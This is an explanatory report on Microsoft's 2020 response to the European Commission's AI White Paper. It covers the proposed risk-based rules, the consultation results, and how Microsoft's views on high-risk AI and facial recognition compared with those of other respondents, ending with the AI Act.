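# Microsoft's 2020 Submission on the European Commission's AI White Paper

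## What did the Commission propose in 2020, and what did Microsoft file?

On 19 February 2020, the European Commission, the executive body of the European Union (EU), published its *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (COM(2020) 65). It used the paper to consult the public on how the EU should regulate artificial intelligence (AI), and Microsoft filed its submission in June 2020. In April 2021, the Commission proposed the AI Act, which has since become the EU's general law on AI.

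The Commission uses white papers, which have no legal force, to present ideas for EU action to governments, companies and the public before it drafts a law, though sometimes no law follows. The stated purpose of the 2020 White Paper on AI was to set out "policy options" for promoting wider use of AI and controlling the risks of certain uses. It did not cover military AI. One part, the "ecosystem of excellence", dealt with investment, research and skills. The other, the "ecosystem of trust", sketched a regulatory framework. The AI Act grew out of this second part, and most of Microsoft's requests concerned it.

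### Why the Commission wanted new rules

Until then the Commission had relied on voluntary guidance for AI specifically. In April 2019 its High-Level Expert Group on AI, a panel of advisers, published ethics guidelines with a checklist for companies, and more than 350 organisations tested the checklist later that year. In a comment to the group dated 30 November, Microsoft (2019) raised the idea of using sector-specific rules, such as those for finance, as models for AI oversight. The Commission concluded from the whole exercise that existing law in many sectors did not specifically cover transparency, traceability or human oversight.

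The regulatory chapter of the White Paper, hosted on the EU Monitor site as the European Commission's *Annexes to COM(2020)65* (2020), starts with existing law. Developers (the organisations that build AI systems) and deployers (the organisations that use them) already had to obey EU rules on data protection, discrimination, consumer rights and product safety. The Commission argued that AI made some of these rules harder to enforce and exposed gaps in others. An opaque system makes it hard for a victim or an authority to prove a breach. General product-safety law applied to products but not services, and it was unclear whether it covered software sold on its own. It also dealt mainly with risks present when a product goes on sale, whereas a machine-learning system can change with every update.

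The White Paper addressed harms to fundamental rights that EU law protects, such as privacy, non-discrimination and freedom of assembly. It also addressed physical harms, such as an accident caused by a self-driving car misidentifying an object on the road.

National governments had begun to act on their own. Malta had a voluntary certification system, Denmark had a prototype "Data Ethics Seal", and Germany's Data Ethics Commission had called for five levels of regulation, from no rules to a complete ban. The European Commission feared that differing national rules would split the single market, but it concluded only that new legislation specifically on AI "may be needed" in addition to adjustments to existing law.

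Although the White Paper was hedged, *Talking Past Each Other?* (Evers, 2024), a study of how the Commission, Google and Microsoft talk about AI ethics, treats it as the point at which the Commission showed that it intended to make binding law. Consistent with this reading, the Commission was already announcing by July 2020 that a regulatory proposal would follow once it had analysed the responses and assessed the likely impact.

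### The sector-and-use test

The Commission chose a risk-based approach, in which legal duties grow with the harm that a use of AI could cause. Under the White Paper, high-risk AI would have to meet new mandatory requirements, and all other AI would stay under existing law. An application would generally have to meet two conditions to count as high-risk.

One condition is that the AI is used in a sector where significant risks are likely. The law would list these sectors exhaustively, and the list would be reviewed periodically. The Commission's examples were healthcare, transport, energy and parts of the public sector, including asylum, border control, the courts and social security.

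The other condition concerns how the AI is used, because plenty of AI in a risky sector is harmless. The Commission gave the example of a hospital's appointment scheduling system. Healthcare may well be on the list, but a flaw in the scheduling software will not normally create a risk serious enough to justify legislation, so the new requirements would not apply. Software that reads scans for signs of cancer would presumably meet the condition. The Commission suggested judging a use by whether it has legal or similarly significant effects on people's rights, whether it could cause injury, death or significant damage, and whether the people affected can reasonably avoid it.

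A test like this could miss dangerous uses in sectors outside the list, so the Commission proposed treating some uses as high-risk in every sector. It named two: AI in recruitment and in other situations that affect workers' rights, and remote biometric identification along with other intrusive surveillance technologies.

Remote biometric identification means identifying people at a distance by matching faces or other bodily traits against a database. The White Paper's definition is narrower than the everyday idea of facial recognition. It covers identifying several people in a public space on a continuous or ongoing basis, and it excludes authentication, such as when an automated border gate compares a traveller's face with a single stored image to confirm the traveller's identity.

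Classifying remote biometric identification as high-risk did not ban it. The Commission pointed out that EU data protection law already allowed it only where its use was justified, proportionate and subject to safeguards. It promised a "broad European debate" on the circumstances, if any, that might justify its use in public places.

The scheme depends on being able to say what an AI system is for. A general-purpose AI model can do many tasks, and companies can build it into many different products, so it has no single sector or use when its developer releases it. The test therefore gives a clear result only for the products that others make with the model, not for the model itself.

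### The duties, and who would carry them

The Commission listed six kinds of requirement for high-risk AI. Training data would have to be broad enough to cover the situations a system is likely to meet, and representative enough, for instance by gender and ethnicity, to guard against unlawful discrimination. Companies would have to keep records of their data sets and of their programming and training methods, and in some cases the data themselves, so that an authority could trace a bad decision to its source. Deployers would need clear information about what a system can do, under what conditions it works and how accurate it should be, and citizens would need to know when they are dealing with a machine, unless that is obvious. Systems would also have to be accurate, give reproducible results, cope with errors and withstand attempts to manipulate them.

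On human oversight the White Paper is more concrete than one might expect. It gives four possible forms:

- A person reviews every decision before it takes effect, as with the refusal of social security benefits.
- The system decides at once and a person can review the decision afterwards, as with a rejected credit card application.
- Someone watches the system while it runs and can stop it.
- The designers build in limits from the start, so that a driverless car, say, stops operating in poor visibility.

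The remaining category consisted of special requirements for particular uses, remote biometric identification above all.

Several organisations are usually involved in developing and using an AI system, so the Commission also had to say which of them would carry which duty. It proposed that each obligation should fall on whoever is "best placed" to address the risk. A developer can deal with risks that arise while it builds the system, but may have little control over what a customer does with it later, in which case the duty should fall on the deployer. (The AI Act uses "provider" for roughly what the White Paper called the developer, and the 2021 draft called the deployer the "user".) The Commission treated liability, or who pays compensation once harm has happened, as a separate question. The duties would apply to any company offering AI products or services in the EU, wherever its headquarters,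 so an American company such as Microsoft would have to comply on the same terms as a European one.

High-risk systems would have to go through a conformity assessment, a check that a system meets the legal requirements, before they reached the market. The EU already used such checks for many products, and the Commission wanted to build on them. The assessment could include testing, inspection or certification, and could cover the algorithms and the data sets used to develop them. If a system failed because of its training data, one remedy would be to retrain it in the EU. Systems that keep learning while in use might need repeated assessments.

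The Commission conceded that a prior check does not suit every requirement, such as the duty to provide information, which an assessor can hardly verify in advance. National authorities would therefore also monitor systems after release. The Commission thought this especially important for fundamental rights, where the risk depends on context.

For AI that was not high-risk, the White Paper suggested a voluntary label. A company could choose to meet the high-risk requirements, or a similar set, and use the label to advertise that it did. Once it opted in, the requirements would be binding.

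### The consultation and its results

The Commission published an online questionnaire with the White Paper. Its three parts covered how to support the development and uptake of AI, what a regulatory framework should look like, and how to handle safety and liability. The White Paper gave 19 May 2020 as the deadline, but the consultation ran from 19 February to 14 June, according to the Commission's results page, also titled *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020).

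Thierry Breton, then the commissioner for the internal market, said the consultation had received "more than 1200 contributions" in a statement that PubAffairs Bruxelles reproduced under the title *The Commission welcomes final Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*. The Commission's summary report put the number at more than 1,250, according to Wahl (2020), in *Commission: Interim Report on Consultation of AI White Paper*. Both figures are minimums, so they do not conflict. *AI Regulation in the European Union* (2023), a study of what companies, campaign groups and other non-state actors wanted from the law, left out 460 responses that lacked information on the respondent's identity. It also reports that later consultations on the AI Act drew fewer submissions.

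Respondents split on the White Paper's central question, whether to confine new rules to high-risk AI. According to Wahl's account of the summary report, 42.5% favoured that limit and 30.6% were sceptical of it. 90% feared that AI could lead to violations of fundamental rights. The Product Liability Directive makes producers liable for defective goods, and 60.7% wanted the EU to revise it to cover risks from certain AI applications, while 47% wanted changes to national liability rules for all AI applications.

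These percentages describe people and organisations who cared enough to answer a long questionnaire about AI policy, so they are a poor guide to European public opinion. *Artificial Intelligence across Europe* (2023), which reports a survey of 4,006 people in eight EU countries, found a very positive attitude towards AI among respondents who rated their own knowledge of it as low. The survey asked different questions, so the results aren't directly comparable, but the contrast is a reason not to treat the 90% as general opinion.

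The responses did not commit the Commission to a particular kind of law. A preliminary impact assessment in 2020 still listed four options, from a soft-law approach to an instrument with binding requirements. The Commission had not decided how broadly a binding instrument would apply or whether products would be checked before or after release. In December 2020, Wahl expected legislative proposals in the first quarter of 2021 at the earliest, and the Commission issued them a few weeks after that quarter ended.

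### Microsoft's response

Microsoft published its response on 15 June 2020, the day after the consultation closed. Casper Klynge, who then led Microsoft's government affairs work in Europe, presented it in *Trust and Excellence Made in Europe*, a post on the company's blog. Klynge gave no filing date, but the deadline implies that the Commission had the document by 14 June.

Searches for the full response found no copy, so any account of its content must rely on Klynge's published summary, in which Klynge offers only "a couple of highlights". The full text is probably among the individual contributions that the Commission released in July 2020.

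Microsoft also responded in 2020 to the Commission's Inception Impact Assessment, a preliminary study of legislative options, and that response is easily confused with the White Paper submission. Evers describes the White Paper submissions as core sources, but the appendix to Evers's study lists only the impact assessment response for Microsoft in 2020. Evers's findings on what Microsoft wanted from binding law are therefore useful evidence about the company, but weak evidence of what it wrote in the White Paper submission.

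Klynge commended the Commission for proposing a framework for high-risk AI and then listed five main suggestions:

- The EU should give those who build and use AI an incentive to adopt governance standards, such as openness by developers about a system's limits and risks, and should make this a legal duty, at least for high-risk uses, if they do not do it voluntarily.
- The cost of compliance should not keep a product off the market where AI could make it safer or better.
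- Risks to safety and risks to fundamental rights call for different rules and different ways of checking compliance.
- The law should specify which requirements apply to developers, deployers and other end users, and should place each responsibility on whoever can best meet it.
- The EU should rely on existing laws as far as possible, and adopt new ones where it needs them.

Microsoft partly agreed with the White Paper, which had already proposed to assign each duty to the party best placed to carry it out and said that existing law would continue to apply. The request for separate treatment of safety and fundamental rights went further, because the Commission had discussed the two kinds of risk separately but proposed one list of requirements for both. Klynge's post does not discuss the sector-and-use test, the two uses that would always count as high-risk, or whether high-risk systems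 should be assessed before sale.

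## How did Microsoft want AI risks to be regulated?

Microsoft accepted that the law should regulate at least some uses of AI. Its five suggestions were mostly about how that law should fit with companies' own procedures and existing rules, and take account of AI's benefits. Klynge gave each suggestion three sentences at most, so it is usually clear what Microsoft wanted but not how it would work. Other respondents published more detailed versions of similar ideas, which help show what the suggestions could have meant in practice but are not evidence of what Microsoft wrote in its full response.

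### Governance standards, voluntary at first

Klynge wanted the EU to encourage governance standards, a company's internal rules on who reviews an AI system before release, what they write down and what they tell customers. The one example Klynge gave was that developers should be open about the limitations and risks of any AI system. Klynge's fallback was a legal duty, "at least for high-risk use cases".

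The European Commission had already included a similar duty in its requirements for high-risk AI and would have made it compulsory from the start, whereas Microsoft wanted to try incentives first. Microsoft went further than the Commission in scope, however. Its example covered any AI system, and the words "at least" allowed for a legal duty outside the high-risk category, where the White Paper proposed only a voluntary label.

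The effect of this suggestion would depend on details that Klynge left out, such as what the incentives would be, how long companies would have to respond and who would decide that the voluntary stage had failed. It would be close to the Commission's plan if companies had a year to respond, but could mean a long period of self-regulation if there were no time limit.

Microsoft was well prepared for governance standards. In January 2020 it had announced an Office of Responsible AI, which sets company-wide policy, helps staff and customers put it into practice, reviews sensitive uses and works on public policy, according to CCS Insight's *Microsoft Seeks Responsible AI*. A start-up would have to build all this from nothing. Microsoft had recognised this problem in its November 2019 feedback to the Commission's expert group. It said it was an open question how to help firms with limited resources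 use the group's checklist, and suggested that the Commission set up a team of experts to work with companies.

People affected by AI systems would bear the risk that voluntary standards proved weak. In a submission quoted in *AI Regulation in the European Union*, the Platform for International Cooperation on Undocumented Migrants, a Brussels campaign group, told the Commission that a trusted outside body should evaluate compliance.

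### Room for products that make things safer

Microsoft also asked that compliance costs not keep a product off the market if AI could make it safer or better. The sector-and-use test does not account for such benefits, because it is based only on what could go wrong. A tool for reading cancer scans would be high-risk whether it missed more tumours than a radiologist or fewer. The European Commission did say that the rules should not be "excessively prescriptive" or put a disproportionate burden on small firms, but it did not propose comparing an AI system with whatever it would replace.

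DIGITALEUROPE (2020), a trade association for the digital industry, argued more fully for such a comparison. It wanted risk assessments to consider the downsides of not using AI, and warned against holding AI to far higher standards than other methods. It argued that such standards might lead companies to choose an inferior technique simply because the rules for it were easier to meet.

This concern is reasonable, but nobody knows that an AI product is safer until someone has tested it, and testing is a large part of the compliance cost. The benefits and harms may also fall on different people, as when a diagnostic tool improves accuracy overall but does worse for a minority of patients. BEUC, which represents consumer organisations across Europe, therefore asked the Commission to keep technologies that pose significant harm out of use until they had passed testing and certification (BEUC,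 2020).

Klynge did not say whether Microsoft wanted exemptions, lighter requirements or public help with costs. In later comments to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which was drafting a framework for managing AI risks, Microsoft argued that risk management may need to include cost-benefit analysis. Some bad outcomes would then be "tolerated given the overall expected value delivered by a system".

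### Separate rules for safety and for fundamental rights

Microsoft asked for different rules and compliance regimes for the two types of harm, probably because one is easier to test for in advance, although Klynge did not state this reason. An inspector can test whether a car's automatic brakes work before anyone buys the car. It is much harder to test in advance whether software that ranks job applicants will discriminate, since that depends partly on who applies and on what the employer does with the ranking. Microsoft had drawn a related distinction in 2019, when it told the expert group that immediate physical harm to users and longer-term harm to society were both important, but that guarding against them meant giving up different kinds of benefit.

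The White Paper would have applied one list of requirements to both. DIGITALEUROPE also objected to this and gave two examples. If a system works badly for some ethnic groups because its training data lack diversity, the law could set minimum accuracy levels for each group. Software that predicts collisions on a production line needs a different safeguard, since accuracy by ethnic group is irrelevant to it.

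Who would gain from the split depends on what the rights regime contained. Continuing checks on how deployers use a system could protect people better than a single test before sale, but a weak regime could leave a rejected job applicant with less protection than someone buying a machine such as a lawnmower. DIGITALEUROPE's proposals leaned towards the weaker version, because it wanted to limit any new conformity assessments to cases with a serious risk to health and safety, and to let companies carry out the assessments themselves. Klynge's post does not show which version Microsoft had in mind.

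Some systems would fall under both regimes. If a medical tool misses a disease more often in one ethnic group, that is a safety failure and may also be unlawful discrimination. The law would have to specify which checks come first, or require both.

### Duties for whoever can best meet them

Microsoft largely repeated the Commission's position on how to divide duties. The Commission wanted to assign each obligation to whoever is "best placed to address any potential risks", and Klynge wanted to place responsibilities on "those best placed to comply with them". The difference in wording is too slight to show that Microsoft meant something else, although the organisation that can most easily comply with a rule is not always the one that can most reduce the risk.

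Microsoft also asked for the law to specify which requirements apply to whom. The Commission had set out a principle and one example but had not gone through its list of requirements. Microsoft held this view before the White Paper came out. In November 2019, it had asked the expert group for separate versions of its checklist for developers and deployers, because their needs differ considerably.

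The principle is hard to apply when several parties are well placed to address the same risk. If a face-matching system makes more mistakes with darker-skinned people, whoever assembled the training data could add more images, the developer could adjust the model, and the deployer could have staff check every failed match. BSA's *AI for Europe* suggests adapting a distinction from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, to deployers and developers. The GDPR separates the "controller", which decides why and how to use personal data, from the "processor", which handles the data on the controller's behalf. BSA is a trade association for software companies.

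Microsoft had a commercial interest in how AI risks were regulated, because it sells AI tools that customers build into their own products. It often cannot know what a customer will do with a tool, so a rule that made deployers responsible for how they use AI would spare it duties it could hardly fulfil. The burden would fall on deployers such as small banks or hospitals, which may lack the expertise to judge what they have bought and would depend on the developer for information.

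A developer can still control part of what happens after the sale. Natasha Crampton, who led Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI, gave an example at a company forum in Brussels in early March 2020. She said a developer could tell customers about a product's limits and also design it not to capture images in poor light, Information Age reported. Microsoft returned to the division of duties in 2021, when it commented on the draft AI Act.

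### Existing law first

Microsoft's last suggestion was to rely on existing laws as much as possible and adopt new ones where needed. The European Commission had said almost the same. It wanted to limit changes to "clearly identified problems for which feasible solutions exist", and to leave matters already covered by existing law, such as medical devices, under that law. Participants in the consultation disagreed mainly about how many gaps there were in existing law, and Klynge did not name any.

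Microsoft's earlier feedback suggests that it preferred separate rules for each sector. Microsoft pointed to financial regulation as a possible model, and argued in 2019 that a single overarching regulatory document would probably not give practitioners or regulators enough flexibility. That argument was about guidance on avoiding bias, so it does not show that Microsoft opposed a general AI law.

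Companies in heavily regulated sectors would gain most from this approach. A maker of medical devices, for example, would keep its current regulator and avoid a second set of tests. DIGITALEUROPE took this view furthest and saw "little to no gaps" in the law on safety and liability. BEUC thought the existing framework was unfit to deal with the risks of AI. It pointed to lenders' algorithms for scoring applicants, which can use data on where people live, what they browse and what they buy. According to BEUC, the resulting decisions are largely unregulated and often discriminatory. Where no sector regulator checks such decisions, applying existing law first means the people affected must rely on general rules, such as those on data protection and discrimination.

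### What Microsoft treated as sensitive

None of the five suggestions defines high-risk AI, and Klynge neither endorsed nor rejected the sector-and-use test.

The best evidence of Microsoft's thinking at the time comes from Crampton's remarks at the Brussels forum, about two weeks after the Commission published the White Paper. She welcomed the proposals and supported an "incremental approach" that concentrated on higher-risk applications. The scope of regulation, she said, should reflect how severe the potential harm is. Information Age reported three categories of use that Microsoft treated as sensitive:

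- **Denial of consequential services.** Someone could fail to get an important service because of the system, for example a loan.
- **Risk of harm.** The system could cause serious physical, psychological or material harm, as in safety-critical uses.
- **Infringement of human rights.** The system could interfere with rights such as privacy, freedom of assembly or freedom of speech. Crampton's example was city-wide surveillance in a country with a poor human rights record.

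Microsoft's categories of sensitive use overlap heavily with the Commission's criteria for a risky manner of use, which also included significant effects on people's rights and the possibility of injury. The main difference is that Microsoft's categories have no list of sectors, so a use is sensitive because of what it could do to people, whatever the sector.

Crampton was describing how Microsoft decided which projects needed closer internal review, not proposing a legal definition. Microsoft later recommended very similar categories for public use. Its comments to the US standards institute listed as the "highest risk use cases" those that harm legal rights or life opportunities, cause significant physical or psychological injury, or harm fundamental rights. This makes it more likely that in 2020 Microsoft would also have preferred a definition based on use, but it doesn't prove that the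 White Paper response asked for one.

### An illustration: the wrongly refused loan

In a hypothetical example, a person applying for a bank loan online uploads a photo of their identity card and takes a picture of their face, and software compares the two. The software wrongly reports that the faces do not match, and the bank refuses the loan. Crampton also used a misidentified loan applicant to explain the category of denied services.

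Under the sector-and-use test, a regulator would first have to check whether finance is a listed sector. The Commission did not include it among its examples. If the final list also left it out, the new requirements would normally not apply to the software, however badly the mistake affected the applicant. If finance were listed, the regulator would then consider how the software was used, and refusing a loan could well count as having a legal or similarly significant effect.

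The Commission wanted to treat some uses of AI as high-risk in every sector, but it is unclear whether these include the bank's. One was remote biometric identification, which the Commission distinguished from authentication. The bank is doing authentication, because it compares one face with one document. The Commission also said that it could consider adding "specific applications affecting consumer rights", but it named none. Yet one of its examples of human oversight of high-risk AI was a rejected credit card application. It seems to have expected the rules to apply to some lending decisions, although its own test did not clearly cover them.

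The use is quicker to classify under Microsoft's categories. It is sensitive in any sector because the software could deny someone a consequential service. But in 2020 that classification led to a review inside Microsoft, which gave the applicant no right to an explanation or a second decision. Only a law built on the same category could have given the applicant those rights. Until then, the applicant would have to rely on existing law, including the GDPR, which applied whether or not the software was high-risk.

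### How other respondents defined high-risk AI

Under the Commission's definition, an application would be high-risk if it was used in a way that made significant risks likely. BEUC called this tautological and DIGITALEUROPE called it circular, but they drew very different conclusions from the flaw.

BEUC called the sector list "confusing and unsuitable". It asked why decisions in two sectors should be treated differently if they use the same technique and a biased algorithm causes the damage. It warned that home assistants, social media feeds and financial services would fall outside the rules, and that consumers would wrongly assume they were safe. BEUC wanted some basic duties, such as transparency, to apply to all AI, with stricter duties as the potential for harm rises and a ban where the harm would be irreversible. It wanted to keep software that claims to read emotions from faces off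 the market until companies had shown that it was harmless. The digital rights group Access Now went further and called for an explicit ban on facial emotion analysis, as European Business Review reported.

DIGITALEUROPE wanted to keep the sector criterion but give more weight to each particular use of AI. It also wanted regulators to consider how likely a harm is, as well as how severe, and to account for safeguards such as human oversight and staff training. Its most consequential request was to remove "immaterial damages" from the definition of risk. It argued that the term is too vague and could include emotional distress. But in the White Paper, immaterial harm includes loss of privacy and discrimination in access to jobs. Dropping the term could have removed much of the protection for fundamental rights, even though DIGITALEUROPE itself used racial bias as an example of a high-risk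 problem.

Not everyone in the software industry rejected the sector criterion. In September 2020, BSA (2020) said in its comments on the Commission's impact assessment that it strongly supported the "risk-based and sector-specific approach". Google wanted a "more carefully nuanced definition" of high-risk applications, but its blog post about its submission, *Responding to the European Commission's AI white paper*, does not offer one.

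Respondents also disagreed about who should check high-risk systems. Google wanted existing review bodies to cover AI. Where no existing regulation covered a high-risk use, which Google thought would probably be rare, companies would assess themselves against official guidance. DIGITALEUROPE preferred internal governance to checks before sale. This could perhaps be backed by a voluntary certificate for a company's whole development process, so that each new version would not need a new assessment. BEUC opposed self-assessment for high-risk systems and wanted independent verification before release, with further checks by authorities afterwards. Microsoft's call for governance standards is compatible with either side, since a company can have good internal procedures and still face outside inspection.

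### Did businesses want weaker rules than everyone else?

A handful of submissions cannot show how typical these positions were. The political scientists Jonas Tallberg, Magnus Lundgren and Johannes Geith examined this in *AI Regulation in the European Union*, using the consultation's questionnaire data. Of the 1,216 responses, they excluded the 460 without identifying information, 119 from organisations outside the EU and 132 from private citizens. Of the remaining 505, 201 came from companies and business associations, 109 from non-governmental organisations (NGOs), 85 from academic institutions and 110 from others, such as trade unions and public authorities.

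The researchers gave each respondent two scores, each from 1 (not important at all) to 5 (very important). The first averaged six answers about possible harms, such as discrimination or danger to safety. The second averaged six answers about mandatory requirements, including training data, record-keeping and human oversight. The researchers then used regression models to estimate the average scores for each group.

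| Group | Concern about AI | Support for mandatory requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Business | 3.92 | 4.18 |
| Academic institutions | 4.39 | 4.54 |
| NGOs | 4.60 | 4.72 |
| Others | 4.57 | 4.76 |

Businesses were less worried than every other group and less keen on strict rules, but they still averaged above 4 on the question of requirements. The gap was wider in countries with stronger commercial AI sectors. Technology companies and their associations scored about 0.4 points lower on concern than other businesses, though the evidence for that difference is weak. On requirements, they scored 4.06 and other businesses scored 4.22, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

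The two scores do not show whether a company wanted a narrow definition of high-risk AI or wanted to assess its own compliance. It could want either and still call human oversight "very important". Google, DIGITALEUROPE and BEUC disagreed most on these two points. The sample is also self-selected, and Tallberg and colleagues are cautious about generalising beyond the organisations that took part.

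It is also unclear whether Microsoft is among the 201 businesses. The researchers included foreign companies that gave an EU address, such as Japan's Fujitsu, which listed Belgium. Microsoft's response would have counted if it gave the address of its Brussels office rather than only its American one. The results were very similar when the researchers added the non-EU organisations back in.

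## What was Microsoft's position on facial recognition?

Klynge's published summary does not mention facial recognition. The Commission had asked whether remote biometric identification in public spaces needed further EU guidelines or regulation. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, reproduces the question in its reply, *European Commission Consultation on the White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020). Microsoft may have answered that question, skipped it or dealt with it in a separate paper.

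Without the full response, the evidence for Microsoft's position is what its executives said elsewhere between July 2018 and 11 June 2020, four days before Klynge's post. They wanted governments to regulate facial recognition soon and opposed a general ban.

### Checking one face or searching a crowd

Facial recognition software turns a picture of a face into a set of numbers and reports a match if they are close enough to the numbers for another picture. Verification, which the White Paper called authentication, needs only one comparison, as at an automated border gate. In identification, the software compares a face with every face in a database, and it can repeat the search for each person who walks past a camera.

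False matches increase with the number of comparisons. Suppose software wrongly matches two different people once in a million comparisons. If a railway station uses it to check 100,000 passengers a day against a watchlist of 1,000 suspects, it makes 100 million comparisons and raises about 100 false alarms a day. A border gate with the same number of travellers makes only 100,000 comparisons because it checks each traveller against the passport they present, and a false match can occur only when someone presents another person's passport. Travellers at the gate also know they are being checked, which may not be true of passengers at the station.

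Like the White Paper, the 2021 draft of the AI Act excluded verification from its category of remote biometric identification. Data protection law still applies to both verification and identification. *Facial Recognition in the Draft European AI Regulation* (Christakis and Becuywe, 2021), a report on a workshop that their research group ran in association with Microsoft, gives the example of two high schools in the south of France that tried out facial recognition to control entry. In February 2020 a French court found that the trial lacked valid consent under the GDPR and that the schools could have used less intrusive means.

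This distinction mattered commercially to Microsoft because people could already sign in to many Windows laptops with their faces. A ban on all facial recognition would have affected that feature, unlike a ban limited to remote identification in public places. But Microsoft also defended uses beyond verification. Its examples of good uses in 2018 included finding a missing child on a street and spotting a terrorist on the way into an arena, both of which require software that searches a crowd.

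### What Microsoft had said by June 2020

Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, called for regulation of facial recognition in July 2018, after an argument over the company's contract with US Immigration and Customs Enforcement. A Microsoft marketing post had mentioned that the agency might use facial recognition. The company replied that the contract covered email, calendars and document management, and that the agency was not using the contract work for facial recognition.

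In Microsoft's post *Facial recognition technology*, Smith asked the US Congress to set up an expert commission. He listed questions for lawmakers, such as whether shops should have to display notices and whether the law should set minimum accuracy levels. Microsoft had already turned down some customers because of the risk to human rights, but Smith argued that this could not solve the problem because a government could buy from a competitor.

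By December 2018 Microsoft had moved from questions to proposals for legislation, which it published in Microsoft's *Facial recognition*:

- Companies that sell facial recognition would have to explain its limits in plain terms and let independent testers check it for accuracy and bias.
- Deployers would have to have a qualified person review the results before making decisions that could injure someone or affect their rights.
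- Businesses that identify customers by their faces would have to display a clear notice, and anyone who then entered would count as having consented.
- Police would need a court order for ongoing surveillance of a specified person in public, except in an emergency that threatened death or serious injury.

The consent rule was the weakest of these. Someone who needs to enter a building has little choice about the cameras inside, and Microsoft acknowledged that European law already went further. The court-order rule was stricter, but it covered only *ongoing* surveillance. As worded, it would not have required an order for a single search, such as identifying the people in a photograph of a protest. Yet Smith had warned in July about a database of everyone at a political rally.

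Microsoft could expect to benefit from mandatory testing. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology had just tested 127 algorithms, and Microsoft said its own were consistently the most accurate or close to it. Testing would also help buyers and the people a system misidentifies, so Microsoft's interest is not a reason to oppose it.

Along with the proposals, Microsoft adopted six principles for its own work: fairness, transparency, accountability, non-discrimination, notice and consent, and lawful surveillance. Under the lawful surveillance principle, it promised not to deploy facial recognition where the company itself judged that this would put democratic freedoms at risk.

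In June 2019 Microsoft took some of these proposals to Brussels. In *Sharing the benefits of AI-driven growth*, Cornelia Kutterer, who worked on EU policy for the company, wrote that legislation on facial recognition was "urgently required" and that the GDPR and its counterpart for police did not fully deal with the risks. She asked for documentation and outside testing but did not repeat the proposal on court orders. In September, in *The stakes are too high to let facial recognition regulation slide* (2019), John Frank, another Microsoft executive, asked for binding rules "now". He wanted human review of high-stakes decisions, such as those on policing, parole and mortgages, and said that politicians should consider "how, where and whether" to use the technology.

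A draft of the White Paper that leaked in January 2020 included a moratorium of up to five years on facial recognition in public places, according to ChannelNews' *Microsoft & Google Clash Over Facial Recognition Tech*. Sundar Pichai, the head of Google's parent company, backed a temporary ban at a conference in Brussels, while Smith responded coolly to the idea, The Japan Times (2020) reported. SC Magazine quoted Smith as preferring to tackle the problem "with a scalpel instead of a meat cleaver". The same week, Microsoft (2020) publicised a podcast in which Frank said that Europe should consider uses case by case rather than ban them all. The final White Paper did not include a moratorium, as EPIC's *EU Commission Seeks Public Comment on AI Plan* noted.

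Microsoft made its last statement before the filing on 11 June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd. Smith said that the company would not sell facial recognition to US police departments until the country had a national law "grounded in human rights" (Vanian, *Microsoft follows IBM and Amazon in barring police from using its facial-recognition*, 2020). He added that Microsoft was not supplying any US police department at the time (Los Angeles Times, *Microsoft says it won’t sell facial recognition software to police*, 2020). The company was therefore giving up possible future sales rather than existing customers, and the pledge did not cover police in Europe.

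If the full response discussed facial recognition, it most likely asked for binding rules on testing, transparency and human review, and argued against a ban. This is an inference from two years of consistent statements by Microsoft. It is harder to infer from them whether Microsoft asked the EU for the court-order rule, or for a halt to sales to police like the one it had just announced in the United States.

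### The case for a ban and the case for regulated use

Access Now (2020) told the Commission that mass surveillance should never be allowed, however accurate or cheap it became. Machine learning had greatly reduced the cost of processing video, so governments could afford to watch far more people. Access Now wanted bans where no safeguard or remedy could repair the harm. It argued that untargeted scanning of public places could never be necessary or proportionate, and EU law requires any interference with fundamental rights to be both. It also noted that existing law had failed to stop governments from deploying unlawful systems, which is a reason to doubt that they would respect further conditions.

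EDRi was equally firm, telling the Commission that biometric identification "should never be allowed in publicly accessible spaces". It feared that continuous surveillance would irreversibly damage privacy, freedom of assembly and the presumption of innocence. Someone who expects the police to identify every face at a demonstration may stay at home, even if every identification is accurate.

Microsoft's best argument on the other side was that narrower rules could prevent the worst uses of facial recognition and keep the valuable ones. It cited a trial in New Delhi in which police identified almost 3,000 missing children in four days. According to Christakis and Becuywe, France, Finland, the Czech Republic and Denmark told the Commission that public security could justify facial recognition in public spaces under strict legal conditions.

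The New Delhi case is weaker evidence than it looks because Microsoft did not say whether the police had scanned crowds or compared stored photographs, and a ban on scanning public places would not necessarily prevent police from comparing photographs. Smith also argued that the only way to improve a technology is to use it. That may be true of accuracy, although developers can do much of the testing with volunteers. But a more accurate system would only make the surveillance that Access Now feared more effective.

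Microsoft and Access Now were closer on targeted checks. Access Now would have accepted a law permitting them if they were proportionate and people had an effective remedy against abuse. The two still disagreed about whether police may scan everyone in a place to find one person. A court order limits whom the police may look for, but the cameras still process every passer-by's face. Defenders of regulated use can reply that this intrusion is slight if the system deletes the faces that do not match. But passers-by would have to trust the police to delete them and to keep the watchlist short, and Access Now saw little reason for that trust.

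### What the AI Act prohibits and permits

The Commission's draft of April 2021 prohibited police from using live remote biometric identification in public places, with three exceptions. One allowed police to use it to search for suspects in 32 categories of crime, if the offence carried a sentence of at least three years. Police would need prior authorisation from a court or an independent authority, and each member state could decide whether to allow the exceptions. Christakis and Becuywe note that the prohibition did not cover searches of recorded footage, live identification by shops and stadiums, or verification. Microsoft had said in 2018 that it was helping shops use facial recognition, and the draft did not close that market.

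Remote identification systems would still be high-risk, no matter who used them. They would face a stricter conformity assessment than other high-risk AI. An outside body would carry out the assessment unless the developer fully applied official EU standards.

At a panel on 31 May 2021, described in Microsoft's *Will the EU's planned AI regulation safeguard fundamental rights and encourage innovation?*, Microsoft's Kutterer supported the general approach to facial recognition in the Commission's draft and suggested that the law should require more transparency from the police. Daniel Leufer of Access Now called the draft's exceptions "far too broad" and objected that governments could still buy the technology and install the cameras, so the law would regulate only when they could switch the cameras on.

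That autumn, Microsoft's *A Balancing Act* said that the EU could strengthen protections for people affected by police use of remote biometric identification. The post gave no details and referred readers to the company's full response to the draft. Kutterer's remark in May suggests that police transparency was part of that response.

The European Parliament went much further in 2023, voting to ban all live and most retrospective remote identification in public. EDRi welcomed the vote in a statement carried by EUbusiness. DIGITALEUROPE warned that broad bans could outlaw beneficial and legally required uses, including investigations of child sexual abuse, according to Biometric Update. Member states sought looser rules, and France led a campaign that won exemptions for national security, Investigate Europe reported in *France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation*.

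The final Act of 2024 stayed closer to the Commission's draft than to Parliament's version:

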